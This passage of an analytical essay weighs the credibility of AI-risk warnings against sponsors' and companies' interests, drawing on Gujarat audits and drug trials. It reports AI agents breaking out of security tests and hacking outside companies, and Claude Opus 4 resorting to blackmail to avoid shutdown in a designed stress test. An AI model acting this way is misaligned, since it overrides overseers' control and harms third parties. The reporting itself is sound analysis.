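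Open sponsorship can also hurt the messenger. OpenAI took a group of influencers to a summer-camp-themed retreat in New York's Hudson Valley, where they tried and promoted a new work tool. Straight Arrow's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* reports that followers and other influencers criticised the attendees, who were apparently surprised. Followers who don't mind a sponsorship rarely post about it, so nobody can tell how many minded. Influencers who saw this would still have learned that they could be criticised for disclosing AI money. Unless the law requires sponsorship labels, influencers who add them will lose followers to those who don't.

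The wording of the label matters too. Strahle's first viewers learned that her post was an advertisement but not whose. The Insider later found that someone had edited it to say she was proud to work with Build American AI. That name would satisfy the standard GAO sets for agencies, but it would mean nothing to most of her followers. They would need to know that the group's parent gets most of its money from an AI company's president and an investment firm with large stakes in AI to judge the message. Knowing how many influencers had turned the offer down would also help them.

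### Whether the spending worked

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of this was spent on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a New York seat in Congress. One network supported him and the other opposed him, so one of them could claim victory whatever the result.

After that they pulled back. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, and Leading the Future was spending modestly, mostly on safe seats. Observers who spoke to Sledge thought the donors had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign-finance watchdog, said the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres. That is plausible, but donors also have a strategic reason to support candidates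 who are sure to win, because the winners will remember who helped. Either way, a high success rate in November would be weak evidence that the spending persuaded voters if most of the winners would have won anyway.

The advertisements were hardly designed to change minds about AI. Koltai found that more than 300 online video campaigns often did not mention it. Leading the Future funded an advertisement in Utah that praised a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and one in Texas that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs on the safety side also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Voters who saw these advertisements learned nothing about AI and had no reason to suspect that an AI executive or an AI safety donor was behind them. The donors could hope that the candidates they helped would be grateful once in Congress.

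The influencer campaigns did try to change opinions, but the visible results are poor. In February 2026 five conservative influencers posted seven similar attacks on a Florida bill to regulate large data centres, the last of them the night before a committee vote. Johnston notes that the bill passed that committee by 24 votes to 1. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans oppose building data centres in their own area. Opposition might have been higher without the campaigns, but nobody ran a comparison like the ones in the vaccine experiments.

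The Nvidia posts are harder to judge because the influencers' followers may not have been the intended audience. Trump had already approved the chip sales when the posts appeared, so the posts cannot have caused his decision. Opposition from Republicans in Congress threatened the sales. The Midas Project, quoted by Cybernews, believes the aim was to make it look as if Trump's supporters were on Nvidia's side. If so, the campaign could have worked without persuading any voters, as long as a few legislators mistook the paid posts for their constituents' opinion.

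## AI companies and their staff as sources of warnings

AI companies also warn the public in their own names, while influencers and super PACs usually speak for someone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Amodei knows far more about AI systems than most of his readers, but he also runs Anthropic, which sells them and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

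### When warning also pays

The engineer whose shares would fall had a 0.4 probability of warning about a dangerous system and a 0.02 probability of warning about a safe one, so her warning had a likelihood ratio of 20.

Suppose that a company also gains from warning, perhaps because the warning impresses customers or helps to pass a law it wants. It will then warn about safe systems more often. If the probability that it warns about a safe system rises from 0.02 to 0.2, and the probability that it warns about a dangerous one stays at 0.4, the ratio of the second probability to the first falls from 20 to 2. A warning should then raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to only about 18%, instead of 69%.

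The difference comes entirely from what the company would do if its system were safe, and this is what its critics are arguing about. They don't need to show that anyone is lying, because a company that sincerely gave the same warning about every model would have a ratio of 1, and its warnings could not help anyone tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

The content of a company's warning also matters. A company can say that AI might be catastrophic whatever its latest model is like, but it is much less likely to say that the model broke into three other companies unless this happened.

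### Four explanations for the same warning

The companies say they warn about AI out of sincere concern. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei says his worries are genuine. Better evidence of sincerity comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* also quotes him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was attacking the companies, so he had little reason to invent a good motive for them.

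Sincere people can still be wrong, and a company can attract people who share the same mistake. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices. A company that attracts people worried about AI will have worried staff whether or not its models are dangerous.

Others think the warnings are advertising. They argue that companies exaggerate the danger because a dangerous model sounds powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. CBS News reports that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of doing this, and Quartz wrote that his January 2026 essay on AI risk also read as "a positioning statement". The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins made a similar criticism of OpenAI after its agents broke out of a security test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called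 the company's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

The advertising argument works well for a warning that a model is extremely good at finding security flaws, since a customer can use the same skill to defend a network. It works less well for a warning that a model may disobey its user, which few customers want. Amodei replies to the critics that people can already verify some of his claims, while others depend on the future. His forecast about the internet should be testable between March and September 2027, although he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so he could still claim to be right if it doesn't happen.

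A third group suspects *regulatory capture*, in which a company uses regulation to protect itself from competition. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes a dispute from November 2025. Anthropic had reported a cyberattack carried out almost entirely by AI, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into accepting rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation. LeCun was not neutral either, because he still worked for Meta, which had released open models.

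Murphy's response shows that warnings can produce demand for rules. Whether the rules would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic depends on their content. In November 2026 Amodei proposed risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself and a slower pace of development. These measures would bind the leading companies first, including his own, but might also make it harder for others to catch up.

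A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices suggests a different kind of self-interest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long written about AI risk, argues in his newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company was protecting its business at the expense of safety. He quotes a milder critic, Charlie Bullock, who found the bill fairly reasonable but weaker in some ways than an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft gave the government much less power to write detailed rules or order an emergency shutdown, and it would have overridden some state laws.

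This looks more like a company seeking manageable rules for itself than harsh ones for its rivals. Bullock also suggests a more sympathetic reason, that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those powers. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the section on state laws. thezvi reproduces Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but was not satisfied by it.

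The last explanation is that a company expecting lawsuits may want to show that customers and investors knew the risks, so its lawyers will include a warning however unlikely the harm. This explains warnings in a share-offering document well but Amodei's essays poorly, because a chief executive who predicts catastrophe in public makes it easier for a plaintiff to argue that his company knew about the danger and carried on. Hutchins found OpenAI's statement odd for a similar reason, since he would have expected lawyers to write it instead of marketing staff.

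Amodei has also said that new legislation should not weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause, and that obeying it should not protect them from lawsuits. thezvi quotes the passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company preparing a legal defence would be more likely to ask for weaker liability and protection from lawsuits.

All four motives may be present at once. Amodei could fully believe a warning and also notice that it helps his company. Looking at what the company gave up can help a listener judge his motives.

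### What the companies gave up in 2026

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed inconsistent with its warnings. Amodei answered with a list of actions that he said had helped safety and cost the company a lot. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces much of the exchange.

One of Amodei's examples is Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had models of this class in February but offered them only to selected partners until June, so that companies could repair their systems first. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. This is a good example of a costly act, because the company gave up sales over the danger it was describing, although telling the public that a model is too dangerous to sell is also excellent publicity.

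Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons block many harmless requests to catch nearly every dangerous one, and Amodei says that competitors use this to win customers. Turning away paying biologists brings Anthropic no obvious publicity, so it is stronger evidence than another essay would be that the company fears this particular misuse.

The company also refused to change its models' safeguards as the Pentagon wanted. *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". The refusal had serious consequences for the company, which suggests that it will sometimes put a principle before revenue, but this provides little evidence about how dangerous its next model will be.

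The government imposed another large cost that Anthropic had not chosen. On 10 June Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing of advanced models, and he says he also argued there that the government should be able to block their release. Two days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts the company's objection that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product. The company may have been right, since it said that other models carried the same risk. Still, it was disputing a government decision to stop its models after Amodei had asked for a power to stop dangerous ones.

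*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps that required less immediate sacrifice than its title suggests. In the first, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever its competitors did. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide, depend on others. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slowed down equally, the leading ones would keep their places. This makes the proposal convenient for Anthropic, but it also makes competitors more likely to agree.

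Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the proposal and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, also agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. A company that did this would lose some revenue for a while but continue to race in private.

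OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 and shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Such delays are expensive for a company that depends on releasing better models. However, its agents had already attacked another company, and members of Congress were calling for hearings. A second attack might have cost it far more than the delay, so even a company that cared only about money might have paused.

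Anthropic's largest step in the other direction was to drop its pledge to slow or stop development if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level of safeguards before reaching the current one. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 without having fully done so, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

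The pledge to pause had also been useful to outsiders. If they believed Anthropic would stop when it could not control the risks, the fact that it had not stopped could give them some reassurance. Amodei still says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he decides whether it has reached that conclusion, and nothing forces him to act on it.

| Act | What it cost | Why it was also convenient |
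|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos until June | Months of wider sales and part of its lead | It advertised the model's power |
| Anthropic blocks many biology requests | Customers, some of whom went to competitors | It reduced the risk of a scandal |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's changes | A government blacklisting | It may have pleased some staff and customers |
| Amodei calls for coordinated pacing | Little, unless others agree | The leading companies would keep their places |
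| OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model | Delayed products | It avoided another incident under scrutiny |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Some of its reputation | It can keep up with competitors |

### Claude's break-ins and the letter to Congress

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies. According to SAN, two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them. Disclosing this was clearly against Anthropic's interest, because it could probably have kept those two break-ins secret. The disclosure was a little less damaging to Anthropic than it looks, since OpenAI had admitted to something worse the week before.

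OpenAI has sometimes been less forthcoming. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it.

Anthropic was open about the incidents but more defensive about their cause. Calvin quotes a letter to Congress in which the company said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." He says Anthropic later retreated from this claim. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had given Claude access to the internet. This explains how Claude reached the internet, but not what it did next. Anthropic says some models stopped once they realised they had broken the rules of the test, while older ones carried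 on.

In his September essay, Amodei treats the OpenAI agents' behaviour as misalignment and acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive therefore used these events to warn the public about misaligned AI, while the company told legislators in its letter that its own cases were not evidence of misaligned goals. By early September, Anthropic had conceded that Claude was not "perfectly aligned", according to the headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

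Legislators wanted evidence they could examine themselves. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, complains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic released the logs he requested. He adds that Anthropic did not say how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. The public would learn more from that number than from a general warning, though it might embarrass the company. Anthropic may have good security reasons for withholding some records, but those reasons seem less likely to apply to a simple count.

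### Ninety-three pages for investors

Anthropic had to disclose risks to investors when it filed to sell shares, and 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover them. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The website The State of AI had argued before the filing that existential risk was an unusually easy subject for Anthropic to raise, because talking about it helped set the company apart from competitors. The same words have legal consequences in a securities filing, which the company's officers and directors sign. This is Lupia's penalty for lying, and it should make the filing more believable than an essay.

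But the penalty applies mainly to companies that hide serious risks, because investors have little reason to sue one that warned about a disaster that never happened. Lawyers therefore tend to include any plausible risk, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic considers an AI catastrophe possible enough to mention, but it doesn't show whether the company thinks the probability is 1% or 20%.

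Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the filing by SpaceX, which also competes in AI, had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250. Ordinary legal caution would not easily explain such a large gap between the two companies' filings, though they have different businesses and may have had different lawyers. In their letter in Anthropic's filing, the founders also make the danger part of the case for buying the shares. They write that they started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

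### The blackmail experiment

One risk in the filing, blackmail, was already famous because of an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how researchers gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. All the models tested tried to avoid the shutdown, some in worrying ways. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

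The researchers had designed the scenario to get this result. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that if a model tried to email the chief executive, they would add a line saying he was on a plane. They kept closing off alternatives until the harmful choice seemed to serve the model's goal best. Lynch points out that they never told the model to blackmail anyone, and that it could always have accepted being replaced.

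News reports on the study carried headlines such as "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and someone mentioned it in Congress. Transformer found that most coverage failed to emphasise how hard the researchers had tried to produce the blackmail, but CBS News called the study "an extreme stress test".

In July 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised studies that look for "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims. They said many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and encouraged exaggerated conclusions. A control condition might show, for instance, whether a model was just following what it took to be its instructions. The researchers compared the studies to work from the 1970s in which scientists who hoped to talk to apes read too much into a few signs. Sacks went further and called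 the studies' methods "effectively designed to grab headlines".

Lynch was open about wanting to get people's attention. He thought it important to educate the public about the risks, and asked what could do that better than a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher on the study, argued that they had very prominently described it as a stress test, not normal use, and that others were responsible for misreading it. Sören Mindermann, a co-author who was also scientific lead of the first *International AI Safety Report*, said, as the institute itself had, that its criticisms did not apply to every study. He agreed that the field's researchers need better training in experimental design, but thought AI changes too quickly to do without faster, rougher tests.

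The defence is convincing if the claim is only that a model *can* do this, just as an engineer is right to overload a bridge to find out whether it can collapse. But the headlines encouraged readers to draw conclusions about how models *tend* to behave, and for that the experiment has the same weakness as a funder's choice among ten experts. Suppose one model would resort to blackmail in half of all scenarios and another in one in a hundred (both figures are invented). A team that tried 300 different scenarios would almost certainly see the first model do it at least once, and would have about a 95% chance of seeing the second do it. A reader could hardly tell the two models apart from the resulting headlines without knowing how many scenarios the team tried and how often each one led to blackmail.

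The institute's researchers take the risk seriously and want to measure what models are inclined to do by stating hypotheses in advance and testing them. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, considers frightening demonstrations a valid way to get policymakers' attention but thinks people should keep them separate from scientific measurement. That is difficult when one company publishes both, because a journalist may not know which kind of result she has been given.

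### Employees who speak for themselves

An AI company's staff may know as much as its chief executive and have different reasons to speak. In 2026 more than 1,100 technology employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control how fast AI advances. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* says the signatories included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

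Amodei signed the letter too, so Anthropic employees risked little by signing it. People whose employers disliked the letter risked more. A large number of signatures shows that more than a few people share the concern, but the signatories all endorsed the same text, and readers do not know how many of their colleagues declined to sign. Others also strengthened the letter's message when they repeated it. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the letter when he asked three chief executives to "pause" the development of new models, a bigger step than the signatories had requested from the government.

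NDTV reported that Coxon resigned before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares in a company that may be worth over $1 trillion. He had also worked at both of the companies he criticised. Both facts make him a strong witness on how the companies behave, but they don't give him any special ability to predict human extinction by 2030. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

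Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed there, said publicly that Coxon was correct. The State of AI reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan to ensure that AI behaves as intended when it is far more capable than people. The percentage is close to what Anthropic's leaders already say, so stating it was probably not much of a risk for him. Admitting that there was no plan was riskier, because he works for a company that was about to sell shares, and he is well placed to know whether it has one.

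### Shares, contracts and the law

An AI company employee who owns shares in the company may reduce their value by revealing a serious fault. But if general talk of danger makes the company look powerful and responsible, she may gain from it, as the company does. Listeners should therefore give more weight to a shareholder's criticism of a particular safeguard than to the same person's fears about AI in general.

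Contracts can also keep staff quiet after they leave. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped these terms after Vox reported on them.

A secret contract of this kind misleads the public much as secret funding does. When the engineer in the earlier example was free to speak, her silence lowered a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 6%. If a contract makes her ten times less likely to speak, whether the system is dangerous or safe, her silence should lower the estimate only to about 9.7%. A listener who doesn't know about the contract will be much more reassured by former employees' silence than they should be.

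Whistleblower laws can restore some of this lost information by making it illegal to punish people who report a danger. California's AI safety law, SB 53, which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass, protects certain employees who work on safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. It doesn't give them a general right to publish what they know. An employee worried about a model may therefore be able to speak safely to the state's attorney general but not to a journalist, and the public will hear about the concern only if an official acts or speaks.

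Anthropic's draft federal bill would have left whistleblower protection to the states, according to Cimino. That would have preserved California's law but added no protection for workers in states without one. Anthropic also hired METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate Claude's break-ins. Reuters reports that employees may share confidential information with METR during the investigation, which was due to last eight weeks unless both sides agreed to extend it.

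## Who pays the inspector in Gujarat's pollution audits

Anthropic chose the organisation that would investigate Claude's break-ins. In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently when they wrote *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to find out how much this arrangement distorts auditors' reports and whether another would work better.

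### Cheaper than the test itself

3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the experiment, explains in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) how the audits began. In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal. Gujarat's High Court responded by requiring highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

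As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years running and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants told the researchers that they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

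The board hardly looked at the audit reports because it thought they were unreliable. Industry tried unsuccessfully to get the court to abolish the audits because the board did not act on them.

### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The new system changed four things:

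1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements *backchecks*.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks (the top half) earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000.

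Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements for both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys. They reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself for 73% of plants. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, which suggests that the auditors' readings were not clustered there because factories were cleaning their smoke just enough to pass.

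The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so the old audits had hidden good performers as well as bad ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a reading just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. For particulates, 39% of auditors' readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

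These figures imply that an auditor's "pass" became much more reliable under the new system. Assuming auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, such a reading was only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as one over the limit under the old system, and about 7 times as likely under the new one. A reader who took the auditor's word would have been right about two-thirds of the time before the change and more than nine times in ten afterwards.

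In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit if the plant was in the new system. So the change did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, and a regulator who had investigated these firms' honesty might have learned little about which of their reports to believe.

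### What the factories did

Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it from 0.21 to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on where the cap is set.

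The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. More accurate reports gave these plants much more reason to clean up than the others. The board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

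### Which change made the difference

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some changes would probably not work alone. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Backchecks have less effect if lenient auditors win more clients, and a randomly assigned auditor may still skip steps if the fee does not cover the work.

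When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old system after a surprise backcheck at one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

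The experiment gives good reason to adopt the whole package but much less reason to adopt only one part, such as paying AI assessors from a common pool while the companies still choose them. It also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period, the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### What Gujarat kept

In 2012, the board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecking by academic experts. They also needed the High Court's permission, which they did not get until 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, software has assigned the auditors, so neither the board nor the factory can choose them. The factories still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price.

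J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said auditors would also have their work "double-checked for accuracy". Yet 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and nobody was returning to the factories to repeat the measurements. An official at a desk can spot a missing page or an implausible number, but can't tell a false reading just below the limit from a true one. Officials did not explain the omission. 3ie suggests the board may have lacked staff or money, or existing auditors may have used their influence.

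Gujarat therefore adopted a system that the experiment had not tested. It is probably better than letting factories choose their auditors, since auditors can no longer win business by being lenient. But a factory can still bribe the auditor it is assigned, and without backchecks the auditor is less likely to be caught.

The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar schemes but had not introduced them by 2019, partly because they had no system of outside auditors to reform. The national government issued its own audit rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random assignment and bar auditors with financial or family links to a project. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that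 companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. An auditor chosen and paid by the client still has a conflict of interest, even with no other ties to the client.

### Sponsored drug trials

Drug companies also pay for much of the research on their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). Their conclusions also matched their own results less often, so some of the bias may enter when researchers interpret their findings.

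The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and did better on *blinding*, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But a company can run a careful trial against a weak competing treatment, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and a reader who checks only the methods of the published trial will miss both.

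The evidence of bias is weaker for drug trials than in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues assigned the payment system at random and had someone else measure the same chimneys. The Cochrane reviewers had to compare different studies, often of different products. Companies may tend to sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, so part of the difference in results could come from the drugs themselves. The reviewers still concluded that there is an industry bias, but they rated the evidence on favourable conclusions as low quality.

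### Whether doctors discount the sponsor

Readers may react too strongly or too weakly to a sponsor's name. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 269 American doctors. The researchers wrote summaries of trials of three invented drugs, varying the quality of the methods (low, medium or high) and the funding statement. The statement named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a US government agency) or was missing.

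The doctors could tell good methods from bad, but they also trusted trials less when industry had funded them. MDedge reports that they were 32% less likely to say they would prescribe a drug if a company had funded the trial than if the summary did not mention funding, and half as willing to prescribe it as when the NIH had funded the trial. The effect was similar for the best and worst trials.

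This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods and not on who paid for it, as Darrow explains in *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (2012). NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a reply, defended the doctors. The Cochrane review also gives them some support, because if sponsored studies tend to favour the product even when their methods look sound, good methods are not enough to remove the doubt. The doctors may still have discounted the trials too much or too little.

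Two other experiments found much less scepticism. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of 75 real company-funded trials. Naming the company, with or without disclosing the researchers' financial ties to it, changed the doctors' average confidence by less than half a point out of 10. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one.

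In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. The psychiatrists rated it 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Asked afterwards, the same psychiatrists agreed strongly that drug companies can influence study results (8.0 out of 10 on average), but they apparently did not apply this belief to the trial they had rated.

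The American doctors knew that the experiment was about funding and that the trials were invented, and each saw several summaries. The French and Dutch doctors did not know the experiment's purpose, and each read only one summary. This may explain the difference, though the samples also differed in country and speciality. If so, a disclosure may have little effect on a busy reader unless something prompts her to think about what it means.

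### Being independent and looking independent

An inspector is independent in practice if he would report the same finding whether it helped or hurt the people who pay him. An audience may wrongly believe that he is independent, or that he isn't.

| | The audience believes the report | The audience doubts the report |
|---|---|---|
| **The payer does not influence it** | A Gujarat audit under the new system | An honest company-funded trial that doctors mark down |
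| **The payer influences it** | A slanted trial whose reader ignores the funding statement | A Gujarat audit under the old system |

The honest trial in the top right is a waste, because doctors may ignore a good drug. The slanted trial in the bottom left is more dangerous, because readers act on a false report without protecting themselves. Gujarat's old audits misled the board less than their false readings might suggest, since officials already distrusted them. But the board couldn't tell which reports were truthful, so it had little use for those.

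More accurate reports alone would not have reduced pollution. The new system gave the board no extra powers to punish polluters, so the dirtiest plants presumably cut their pollution because they expected officials to believe the new reports and act on them.

The remedies also differ. A respected leader, such as the former WHO official who ran Philip Morris International's foundation, can make a body look more independent without reducing its funder's influence. A funding statement can warn readers about a conflict of interest, but the American doctors discounted good and bad trials alike when they saw such a statement. Random assignment makes an auditor more independent, but only people who know how the system works have a reason to trust him more.

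Backchecks can help with both problems. They discourage false reports, and they produce a record of how often each auditor's readings matched the backcheck's. If a regulator published that record, outsiders could use it to decide which auditors to trust, instead of guessing from who paid them.

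## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have outside inspectors, known as *third-party evaluators*, who test their models or review their safety practices. In Gujarat, a college engineer could go back to the same chimney and check an auditor's reading, but these evaluators often work on models that nobody else outside the company can use. If the company removes part of a report, readers may have no other way to learn what was in it. Evaluators and AI companies therefore spent much of autumn 2026 negotiating *publication rights*, the contract terms that set what an evaluator may publish and what the company may block or redact.

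The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that Anthropic chose to investigate Claude's break-ins. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems.

### Promises of editorial independence

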